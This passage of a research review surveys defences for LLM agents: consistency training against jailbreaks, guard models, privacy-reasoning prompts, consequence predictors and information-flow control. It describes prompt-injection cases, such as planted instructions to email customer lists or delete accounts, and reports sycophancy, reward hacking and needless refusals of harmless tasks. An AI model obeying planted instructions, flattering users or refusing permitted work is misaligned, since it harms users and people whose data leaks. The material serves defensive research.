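where the sum runs over the wrapped prompts x, y is the saved answer, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives that answer to x. Suppose the model refuses a clean request but has only a 5% chance of giving the same refusal to the wrapped one. That prompt adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises the chance to 90%, the prompt adds only about 0.1.

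In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore jailbreak wording. They wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks and trained on the cases where the model refused the original request but answered the wrapped version. On ClearHarm, a separate collection of harmful requests, the share of jailbreaks that worked fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test mixed jailbreak styles from the training data with new ones, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar wording.

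The same researchers also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activity instead of its answers. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. ACT minimises the average of

‖h(wrapped) − h(clean)‖²,

where h stands for these activations and the average covers every layer and the stretch of text with which both prompts end.

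Averaged over two test collections, 5.7% of jailbreaks still worked after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful, which is another error caused by wording. The model answered 75.5% of these requests after BCT and 88.3% after ACT, which had no significant effect on the share answered. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data, as developers normally do, would fix the needless refusals, but they didn't test this.

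In BCT the saved answers stay fixed throughout training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models then memorise the training examples instead of learning to ignore the wrapper. In their version, the model writes a fresh answer to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and rates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of that answer. For the token y_t at position t, the difference is

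δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | earlier tokens, wrapped prompt) − log π_T(y_t | earlier tokens, clean prompt),

where π_θ is the model in training and π_T the frozen copy. A large positive δ_t marks a token that the model would probably not have written without the wrapper, and training makes such tokens less likely.

Han and colleagues tested three models on new multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models adopted the suggestion 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the new method. For each defended model, the researchers also trained a separate attacking model to find jailbreak wordings that worked. The new method blocked about 99% of these attacks on harmful requests that were not in the training data. The paper reports 87% for BCT in the abstract but about 95% in the results section, so the size of the advantage is unclear. But BCT did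 more damage to general ability. After jailbreak training with BCT, one model's accuracy fell below 10% on each of three standard tests, while the new method preserved much more of its accuracy.

### When the copied answer is wrong

The BCT loss doesn't measure whether the saved answer is right. Suppose the agent in the salary example refuses to state the figure but agrees to forward the email. If the developer uses "state the salary" as the clean prompt, training will teach the agent to refuse both requests. Using "forward the email" instead will teach it to grant both, and the agent would pass a test of invariance either way.

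Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a model "consistently *unsafe*", so they kept only cases where it had refused the clean request. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens without that filter. They trained models to have a known fault, then applied consistency training and measured the fault again. One fault was sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), which here meant confirming users' incorrect answers to arithmetic problems.

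ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs and raised it by 18.8 percentage points on average. With BCT, sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs and rose by 10.0 points on average, but a split of 7 to 13 could easily be chance. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers they copied were often sycophantic too.

Consistency training doesn't always reinforce a fault. The same two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophantic answers follow a stable pattern, which training can reinforce, while reward hacking takes many forms. Averaged across all the consistency methods they tried, sycophancy barely rose in Llama models with ordinary instruction training. The risk is therefore greatest for a model that makes the same mistake reliably, as an agent would if it always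 treated forwarding as routine.

### Ignoring good hints along with bad ones

Text added to a prompt sometimes deserves attention. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with BCT, ACT and two related methods. The wrapped prompts contained hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Earlier studies had tested only wrong hints, but Gupta and colleagues also tested correct ones, on questions the models got wrong without help.

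Before training, the models followed both correct and wrong hints on more than half of these questions. Training taught them to discount hints in general. They followed both kinds much less afterward, and the two declines were about the same size. Across the four methods, the decline for correct hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the decline for wrong hints.

This is a demanding test because a model that can't answer a question on its own has little basis for telling a good hint from a bad one. The training data didn't encourage it to distinguish them either, since only 239 of the 1,213 training hints were correct, which is no better than guessing among four options. Gupta and colleagues then adjusted the BCT examples to account for whether the hint was right, but this mostly weakened the effect on both kinds of hint. An agent may do better, since it can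 sometimes check a claim such as "the owner has agreed" against a record. But if it is trained to treat every such claim as irrelevant wording, it will learn to ignore real consent.

The training also transferred poorly to new wordings and positions. Every training hint came before the question, and when the hint came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. BCT barely changed how often the Llama model followed five kinds of hint that it hadn't seen in training. Placing the training hints in several positions made BCT work on hints at the end of the prompt too, but it still reduced the influence of correct hints.

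To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers took a few components known to pass a hint's influence on to the answer and set them to the values they would have had without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors. Training had evidently weakened the influence of hints without removing the mechanism behind it.

### The same context with a different action

Contrastive training teaches a model which differences matter. It goes back to counterfactual augmentation, which Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton introduced for text classifiers in 2020. People edited texts slightly so that the correct label changed, and the classifier trained on both versions. The contrast sets described earlier use similar edits for testing.

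In StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues applied a similar idea to agents' actions. A program first picks a type of risk and some tools, and a language model writes a task with one designated unsafe step. The program keeps everything before that step and generates two safe continuations. It also creates a separate harmless task that uses the same tools. Suppose an agent is preparing a report from a web page that contains a planted instruction to email a customer list to an outsider. The four records might look like this:

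| Record | What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Emails the list to the outsider | Unsafe |
| Same context, refusal | Declines to send the list | Safe |
| Same context, safe alternative | Ignores the instruction and finishes the report | Safe |
| Separate harmless task | Emails a report to a colleague who asked for it | Safe |

The first three records have the same context, so the guard can't determine the right label from the planted instruction alone. The fourth record prevents the guard from treating the email tool as a sign of danger.

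StepGuard first learned from 3,000 written examples. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training favours those that score well. The score was

r = ½ · [verdict correct] + ½ · [verdict and type of risk both correct],

where the brackets equal 1 or 0, as before. After the first stage the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe cases correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The second stage therefore gave extra weight to whichever group had the lower accuracy. This brought the figures to 86.4% and 78.4%, so the guard gave up some protection to block less harmless work.

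Zheng and colleagues also trained versions of the guard with parts of the data missing. Adding the harmless tasks that reuse sensitive tools raised the F1 score on AgentHarm steps from 69.2 to 75.2. (F1 combines the share of unsafe actions a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Another version, trained on only two types of risk, judged six unseen types with 74.9% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for the original model and 76.8% for a version trained on all eight. This transfer to new risks is encouraging, but it was probably made easier because the training data followed the same scheme of risks and tools as the test.

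These tests mostly measure sensitivity. They don't establish invariance, because none of them rewrites an action while keeping its effect. The safe and unsafe continuations also differ in wording, and a guard could recognise a refusal without understanding what the refusal prevented. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment does rewrite actions while keeping their effects, but it doesn't explain StepGuard's result.

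StepGuard also makes agents complete fewer harmless tasks in some settings. When it guarded an agent on AgentHarm, the agent's completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, while its score for malicious actions fell from 22.8 to 3.4.

### Rewarding appropriate disclosure

Two teams have used reinforcement learning to teach models contextual integrity. Lan and colleagues (2025) built CI-RL, which trains on tasks written by GPT-4. Each task lists strings that the answer should contain and strings that it should withhold, and the reward depends on which of them appear. This reward is easy to calculate, but it depends on the wording of a disclosure. If the restricted string is "pregnant", a message that says someone is "expecting a baby in May" reveals the same fact without a penalty.

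*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) replaced the string check with human judgement. Language models wrote 1,350 scenarios in which an agent had to send a message or take some other final action, and the researchers paired two responses to each. Then 599 people marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, said which response they preferred, and explained why. They agreed moderately well about leaks but only slightly more than chance about omissions.

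During training, the agent writes four new responses to a scenario. A judge, which is a frozen copy of the model the agent started from, reads the human comments on the two original responses and compares the new ones in pairs. If m_ij is its preference for response i over response j, on a scale from −2 to +2, the main part of the reward for response i is

r_i = ⅓ · Σ m_ij,

summed over the other three responses. A response preferred by 2 points over one rival and by 1 over another, but rated 1 point below the third, earns (2 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Very short responses lose up to 4 points, since an agent could otherwise avoid leaks by saying almost nothing.

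Tamber and colleagues trained three small models this way and also retrained them with CI-RL. The table gives results on 200 test scenarios. A "clean" response neither leaks sensitive information nor omits anything the task needs.

| Model | Training | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| | CI-RL | 45.2% | 54.4% | 24.1% |
| | PrivacyAlign | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
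| Qwen3-8B | None | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| | CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| | PrivacyAlign | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| | CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| | PrivacyAlign | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

CI-RL reduced leaks but increased omissions by 5 to 13 percentage points, so some of its privacy gain came from including less information. PrivacyAlign reduced leaks further with a smaller loss of usefulness, and with Nemotron, omissions also fell slightly. CI-RL used its own training data, while PrivacyAlign trained on scenarios like those in the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Even the best of these models gave a clean response only about a third of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.5 without this training.

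The models trained on PrivacyAlign also leaked less and were more helpful than the original models on two outside benchmarks, PrivacyLens and CIMemories, so the gains carried over to some unfamiliar information flows. They kept their advantage when the agent's instructions included extra privacy advice that had not been part of their training. Nobody tested whether they would treat "forward" and "summarise" alike when both reveal the same fact.

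### Varying the wording of tools

Another kind of training exposes agents to the errors and inconsistencies found in real software. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) changed 199 tool-use tasks in 22 ways, such as adding typing errors, paraphrasing users' requests and tool descriptions, and giving tools misleading names. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on altered tasks from a separate collection.

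Paraphrases and typing errors had little effect to begin with, reducing accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on average for each of 21 models. The drop was 2.0 points for the version of the small model trained on unaltered tasks and 0.9 points for the version trained on altered tasks, a difference well within the margin of error. This experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that training on altered tasks makes an agent less sensitive to how users phrase requests.

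Misleading information about tools was a bigger problem. In a typical failure, the agent chose, from several similar tools, one whose name suggested efficiency but whose description listed a higher cost. The small model got only 18.8% of these tasks right after training on unaltered tasks. Training on other kinds of alteration raised this to 23.0%, and including misleading tool information in the training data raised it to 30.3%. The agent partly learned to ignore a tool's name, but mainly when its training included that problem.

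Zhou and colleagues scored only whether the agent called the correct tool. An agent that sent a salary to the contractor as instructed would count as a success, so the benchmark can't be used to judge whether an agent should refuse.

### Training that weakened judgement

Some training meant to make models safer has made them depend more on wording. The prompt-injection defences described earlier learned trigger words, and Li and Zhao summarise further results from the same two studies. In the worst cases, adding a single word typical of attacks raised needless refusals by 50%, and models rejected harmless reasoning 90% of the time when it came late in the prompt.

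The damage was greater when the models worked as agents. According to Li and Zhao, defended models failed at the first step, before reading any tool results, on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the untrained model. In one set of attacks, the retrieved text contained none of the usual trigger words and presented deleting a user's account as part of routine software testing. The original model refused, but a defended model deleted the account 78% of the time.

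Li and Zhao conclude that this kind of training leaves a model nothing to learn except surface form. StepGuard's results suggest a narrower explanation, that the choice of training examples may matter more than whether the model learns to block things. Certain words predicted the label in the defences' training data, while StepGuard's data breaks many such links by including safe actions in dangerous contexts and harmless uses of sensitive tools. No study has tested this explanation by training the same model on both kinds of data.

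Training on harmless examples can also weaken privacy. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote two responses to each of 3,000 office requests. In one, the assistant used whatever emails and files it considered relevant, while in the other it asked the user first. Both responses solved the task equally well, and neither contained an obvious privacy violation.

Models trained on the first set lost an average of 70.2% of their original accuracy on PrivacyLens, while models trained on the second set lost less than 1.5%. Since the requests were the same, the difference must come from how the assistant treated access to information. The first group apparently learned to treat access to information as permission to use it.

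Ordinary datasets had a similar but smaller effect. Training on emotionally supportive conversations reduced PrivacyLens accuracy by 20% to 24%, and training on customer-service conversations reduced it by 17% to 19%. Training on school mathematics problems caused almost no change. After training on the two conversational datasets, AgentHarm scores changed by at most 2%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the decline.

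PrivacyLens contains only improper disclosures, so a model that became more willing to share everything would do badly even if it could still tell better recipients from worse ones. The paired cases in MPCI-Bench would distinguish a general shift towards sharing from a loss of judgement.

### Which results test invariance or sensitivity

None of these experiments trained an agent on reworded requests for the same disclosure and then also changed the recipient or the user's permission. They cover parts of the problem:

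| Work | New wording, same right answer | Change that alters the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan and colleagues | Jailbreaks and users' suggestions | Harmless requests that look harmful |
| Han and colleagues | Jailbreaks and users' suggestions | Not the main test |
| Gupta and colleagues | New hints and positions | Correct hints in place of wrong ones |
| Zheng and colleagues | Not tested | Safe and unsafe actions |
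| Tamber and colleagues | Not tested | Leaks and omissions, but not in matched pairs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Paraphrased requests, scored for task success | Not tested for safety |
| Goel and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested |

Han and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for invariance, because their attacker searched for new wordings. But a model could also block jailbreaks by refusing too much, as Gemini partly did after BCT. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of correct and wrong hints is the clearest test of sensitivity to added text, and all four methods failed it. Africa and Mani's experiments test neither property directly. They measure whether a fault becomes more common, and that risk is a reason to check the original answers before teaching a model to repeat them.

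Gupta and colleagues describe the most promising approach to combining the two properties, which comes from Wang and colleagues (2026). Wang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on questions whose hints were right half the time, and rewarded the correct answer instead of agreement with an earlier answer. The trained models performed as well as before when the hint was correct. For an agent, the equivalent reward would depend on whether the disclosure was appropriate, so the developer would first have to know who was entitled to the information.

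## Experiments that state or track the effect before the decision

In *SEAM*, DeepSeek carried out far fewer harmful actions when Zhou and colleagues added one sentence about a hidden conflict to the user's instruction. The researchers wrote that sentence already knowing about the conflict. In ordinary use, something has to work out an action's effect before it can be stated. Researchers have tried having the model write out who would learn what, having a model predict an action's effects, and labeling data so that ordinary software can check where the data go. None of these methods changes the agent's weights.

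### Writing out the information flow

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on PrivacyLens, which had found a gap between what models say about a disclosure and what they disclose. Even when given a general instruction to protect privacy, the model tested leaked information in 33.1% of cases, although it judged the information sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked. When it leaked, its reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and focused on finishing the task.

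Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a longer prompt that makes the model list every information flow its message would create, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. The model then decides whether each flow is appropriate and gives a short reason. Finally, it writes the message, leaving out or generalising whatever it rejected.

Suppose a payroll email contains a colleague's salary and the deadline for sending in invoices, and a contractor asks an agent to forward it. The agent's list might look like this:

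| Type of information | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Colleague | User's agent | Contractor | On request, without consent | No |
| Invoice deadline | Company | User's agent | Contractor | On request, for billing | Yes |

The agent would then send the deadline in a new message instead of forwarding the email. A request to summarise the email or copy out its text should produce the same two rows.

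Wang and colleagues compared PrivacyChecker with the general privacy instruction on the 493 PrivacyLens cases. A language model scored each message's helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leakage, general instruction | Leakage, PrivacyChecker | Helpfulness, general instruction | Helpfulness, PrivacyChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 | 2.35 |
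| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 37.5% | 15.9% | 2.65 | 2.49 |

Leakage fell from 33.6% to 9.2% even among GPT-4o's helpful messages, so useless messages don't explain the improvement. But because every PrivacyLens case contains an improper disclosure, the test can't show how often the procedure would make a model withhold a fact it should share.

Writing the judgements down seems to reduce leakage. When the researchers let the model judge the flows without writing its judgements down, leakage rose to 11.4% for GPT-4o and 30.6% for Qwen3-14B. When they gave the models the correct flows from the dataset, leakage fell to 4.3% and 9.8%. The second result probably overstates how well the method works, because the flow in the dataset is the improper disclosure, so supplying it shows the model which item to withhold.

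DeepSeek-R1 still leaked information in 36 cases, which Wang and colleagues sorted by hand. The model had missed the flow of information in only 3 of them. In 18 it had listed the flow correctly but wrongly judged it acceptable, and in 11 it had rejected the flow and then disclosed the information anyway. The other 4 were mostly scoring problems. A program that compared the finished message with the model's list might catch the 11 but not the 18, because the model had listed those flows as acceptable.

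### Adding what the recipient could work out

A complete list of flows can still omit what a recipient could infer. Suppose the agent removes the salary from the payroll email but leaves in a sentence saying that the colleague has reached the top of grade 6. A contractor who has seen the company's pay scale can look up the salary.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for this. The system plans the task and records where each piece of information came from, whom it concerns, why it was collected, and what each recipient already knows. A model then combines the planned disclosures with that background knowledge and lists anything sensitive the recipient could newly infer. Another model checks the disclosures and inferences against the norms of the setting. A final model assesses the disclosure's possible harm and usefulness, then approves the plan, blocks it,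 consults the user or sends it back for changes. For the payroll email, it could send the plan back with advice to drop the sentence about the grade.

The researchers also built a benchmark of 986 sequences of four to eight office tasks, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a list, hidden from the agent, of people allowed to know it. The table shows the share of sequences in which the agent leaked nothing, and the share in which it also completed every task fully.

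| Model | No leak, ordinary agent | No leak, PrivacyFlow | No leak and all tasks done, ordinary agent | No leak and all tasks done, PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 46.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 32.9% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 21.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 26.8% | 19.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
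| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 12.4% |

Every model leaked much less, but the results in the last two columns are weaker. Claude got everything right about as often as before, and GPT-5.4 did so less often. Neither version had leaked anything on 201 of the 240 tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash newly failed, so discretion was not the main cause of its lost work. In most of those 201 tasks, it acted but left out details or used wrong ones, which suggests that the planning itself introduced mistakes.

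A plain instruction to preserve privacy barely helped. In the three models that received it, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell. Goel and Gurevych's prompts in AgentCIBench cut leakage by more than 60%, but they specified what the agent should check, such as who the recipient was. This isn't a controlled comparison because the models and tasks differed, but the contrast fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models leak when nothing makes them consider the information flow.

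The results cover the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the inference step contributed. Inference may not have been the main problem. Of 200 remaining failures that Staab and colleagues classified, 101 involved sending more detail than the task needed, such as a street address when the recipient only wanted to confirm a ZIP code. Another 23 involved context or inference. In one of these, the agent described a debt problem as "medical hardship" to a hospital that could check its own records.

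With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow used 2.9 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent. It can also shift work to the user. GPT-5.4 consulted a simulated user on 89.4% of tasks, and the simulated user accepted most of its proposals. Real users, who already approve more than 90% of Claude Code's permission requests, would probably stop reading such questions. PrivacyFlow also has no program that stops the agent from departing from the approved plan.

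### Predicting what an action will lead to

A disclosure takes effect at once, but some other harms appear later. An agent setting up a programming project might upgrade the computer's own copy of Python. The project then runs, but other programs that depended on the old version stop working. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that a guard should predict an action's consequences instead of judging the action by how it looks now.

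In SafePred, a language model reads the task, the state of the screen, the proposed action and a set of safety rules. It describes the immediate result and the likely long-term result, then lists the rules that the action would break. A formula turns this list into a risk score r(a) for action a, and the agent may proceed only if

r(a) ≤ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developer sets. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

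With a GPT-4o agent, SafePred raised compliance with the rules from 87.0% to 99.0% on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, which tests prompt injection on websites. Task success also rose, from 22.0% to 35.0% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. A guard that used the same model but judged only the current state reached about 93% compliance on both.

The evidence is much weaker for delayed harm, which is the main reason to predict effects at all. The paper's percentages imply that 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks carried delayed risks. With the guard, compliance on these rose from 41 tasks to 44. The paper gives their success rate as 35.0%, but that is its figure for all 100 tasks. It reports 42.9% for the other 56, which is 24 of the 35 successes. The remaining 11 give a success rate of 25.0% on the 44 delayed-risk tasks, where the agent without a guard had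 10 successes.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested a predictor with and without the power to block an agent's actions. In one condition, the agent could consult the predictor but was free to ignore it. In another, a program blocked any action that the predictor rated too risky. On digital workflows, an adherence score from 0 to 100 measured how well agents kept to limits on tools, resources and information flows.

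| Agent | Adherence, no prediction | Adherence, advisory | Adherence, blocking | Completion, no prediction | Completion, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking improved adherence for all four agents, though it used about 6.3 times as many tokens as running without prediction. Advice had mixed effects, and it lowered adherence for Qwen. That fall was probably not chance, because adherence also fell by 5.9 and 4.8 points with two other predictors, while the three runs without prediction differed by at most 2.0 points.

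Advice did little partly because agents consulted the predictor in only 25% to 47% of runs, and partly because they sometimes treated a forecast of no risk as permission to do what they already intended. One agent filed a compliance report after such a forecast, and the evaluator found that it had broken an access rule.

In simulated household tasks, blocking raised Gemini's share of runs that were both safe and successful from 20.4% to 33.0%, but the share fell for the other three agents. GPT-5.6 Terra's share fell by 5.5 points when the predictor became available, even though the agent never consulted it, so small differences in this test mean little.

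Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the predictions that Qwen received in the blocking condition.

| What Qwen received | Adherence | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a copy of the system | 84.7 | 78.3 |

They conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of predictions, but the unrelated text replaced only the explanation. It left the predictor's yes-or-no verdict unchanged, so the program could still block risky actions. Four of the five kinds of tampering kept the verdict. For Qwen, being stopped and made to try again was enough to preserve adherence, while the explanation helped it find another way to finish the task. Explanations mattered more for Gemini, whose adherence also fell when it received unrelated text.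 SafePred's own tests show a pattern similar to Qwen's. Without the explanation of the risk, the agent still followed the rules on all 44 tasks with delayed risks, but completed only 7 of them.

The fifth kind of tampering also reversed the verdict, which would block harmless actions and allow risky ones. Qwen got almost nothing done in that condition, so it had few chances to break a rule, and its high adherence is not evidence of safety.

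Violations still occurred when each action was tried in a copy of the system, which gave the agent real results instead of predictions. An accurate check of one action doesn't show that the next will be safe. Predictions can also change when there is pressure to finish the task. In one household task, the guard blocked an agent from pouring water near a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off, but the strip had no switch the agent could use. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 threshold, and the guard let it pour.

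Prediction may work better when a model can track the relevant facts directly. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) ran simulations without language models and found the fewest safety violations when the predictor modelled the same variables that actions changed.

### Showing an agent how powerful its tools are

Telling an agent how much each tool can do takes less work than predicting the result of each call. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 544 tasks in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* One task is to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The agent can choose from three standard tools, which go through the normal personnel system, and three powerful ones, such as one that writes directly to the database. All six can do the job. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary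 error, but a second call succeeds.

The researchers added a note to each tool's description that classed it as "read", "write" or "administer" and gave it a privilege cost from 1 to 10. As a control, they added notes about response times instead. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of eight models:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
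|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Notes and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

"Too early" means before the model had tried all the standard tools. The notes halved such choices and the response times didn't, so the model was responding to the information about privilege. However, the notes mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In a task to publish an article, the model with no notes tried one standard tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With the notes, it tried all three standard tools before switching. With the notes and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

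The instruction also told models to retry tools at the same level, so some of its advantage may come from that advice rather than from greater concern about privilege. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks without a powerful tool when given the instruction alone than when given the combination.

Two small models kept most of the improvement from the notes when Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers. But a note, like the marks that the Model Context Protocol allows, describes the tool in general and not what a particular call would disclose.

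### Labels that travel with the data

In information-flow control, ordinary software tracks who could learn what. Someone labels each piece of data with the people who may read it. The software copies that label to anything made from the data and checks the label against the recipient before any data is sent. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built an agent called Fides on this principle in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

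Let S(x) be the set of people who may read x. Anything that the agent makes from x and y gets the label

S(x) ∩ S(y),

which contains only the people who may read both. The agent may send x to a set of recipients R only if

R ⊆ S(x),

meaning that every recipient is on the list. Suppose Ana and Ben may read the payroll email, while Ana, Ben and the contractor may read a project plan. A summary of both gets the label {Ana, Ben}, and the software won't let the agent send it to the contractor. It would also block a forwarded copy of the email, or a copy in a folder that the contractor can open, if it counts everyone with access to the folder as a recipient. The rule doesn't mention the verb or the name of the tool, so the verdict can't depend on them. It does depend on the recipient, as it should.

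Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described an ideal for such systems in 1982, called noninterference. It requires that nothing an outsider can observe depends on secret data. Write d₁ =_L d₂ when two states of a system agree on everything the outsider may see. A system P satisfies noninterference if

d₁ =_L d₂ implies P(d₁) =_L P(d₂).

If two mailboxes differ only in the colleague's salary, noninterference requires the contractor to see exactly the same behaviour from the agent in both cases. Forwarding the email or telling the contractor that the colleague "earns more than you" would violate this. So would inviting the contractor to a budget meeting only when the salary exceeded some limit. Even if the invitation didn't mention the salary, its arrival would reveal something about it.

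This standard is too strict for most agents. Costa and colleagues point out that an agent which had read anything confidential could then hardly do anything an outsider might notice. They settle for explicit secrecy, which applies the same condition to the particular series of actions g that the agent took:

d₁ =_L d₂ implies g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

This covers data that the agent copies into a message, but not what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of actions, so the budget invitation would pass.

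Fides also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and can require that untrusted text not influence the decision to take a consequential action. To keep such text away from the main model, it stores a tool's result and shows the model only a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder to the forwarding tool without reading the email, and the software still checks the email's label. If the agent needs a fact from the text, a separate model with no tools can read the text and give a restricted answer, such as yes or no. With suitable rules, Fides stopped every prompt-injection attack in AgentDojo. Attacks got through when the researchers turned the rules off, so the protection came from the rules rather than the model.

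Code is harder to control because a program's text may not show what it will read or send. This also limits the parser that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used to restore tool calls. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by monitoring the program as it runs. The software records which files a command opens and which servers it contacts, and combines the labels of everything the command takes in. It keeps file changes in a separate layer until it has checked them. It checks network requests before they leave, because data can't be taken back once a server has received it.

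The researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive system that had to request approval for every call it couldn't guarantee to be safe. With Flowsh, requests for approval fell by a factor of 5.8 on 17 kinds of office task, from 6.7 to 1.2 per completed task, and by a factor of 22.5 on programming tasks. The agent completed somewhat fewer tasks with Flowsh, 88.2% of the office tasks instead of 96.1% and 67.8% of the programming tasks instead of 77.5%. In 39 of 45 runs with a prompt-injection attack, the first request for approval concerned the attack. However, the approver in this experiment always decided correctly, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people decide better when they can see the effects.

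Information-flow control depends on somebody correctly listing beforehand who may know each fact. If someone marks the payroll email as readable by suppliers, the software will let the agent send it to the contractor. In Staab and colleagues' benchmark, that list is the hidden answer that the agent has to infer.

Labels also tend to become too strict. Flowsh gives a whole file one label and treats opening a file as reading all of it, so one confidential file can restrict everything a command writes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that the label on an agent's working context can also quickly become too restrictive. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion", every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. In the payroll example, a summary that contains only the invoice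 deadline keeps the label of the whole email. The software would therefore stop the agent from sending the contractor a harmless date, although PrivacyChecker would probably allow it.

Some useful tasks therefore need exceptions. When nobody was available to approve them, the agent in Flowsh completed 58.8% of the office tasks, down from 88.2%. The entire drop came from tasks that involved both untrusted and confidential data, where the agent completed 6 of 27 runs instead of 21.

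Flowsh's rule for network requests makes an exception when nothing untrusted has influenced the agent. It then lets confidential data go to anyone, because it assumes that a trusted user intended the transfer. Such a rule could have stopped the stranger who wrote to Jarvis if the software had labelled the stranger's messages as untrusted. It would not stop an agent that misjudges its own user's request, like the one that sent Nora a to-do list full of private errands. Developers can remove the exception, but Kim and colleagues expect that users would then have to approve more harmless actions.
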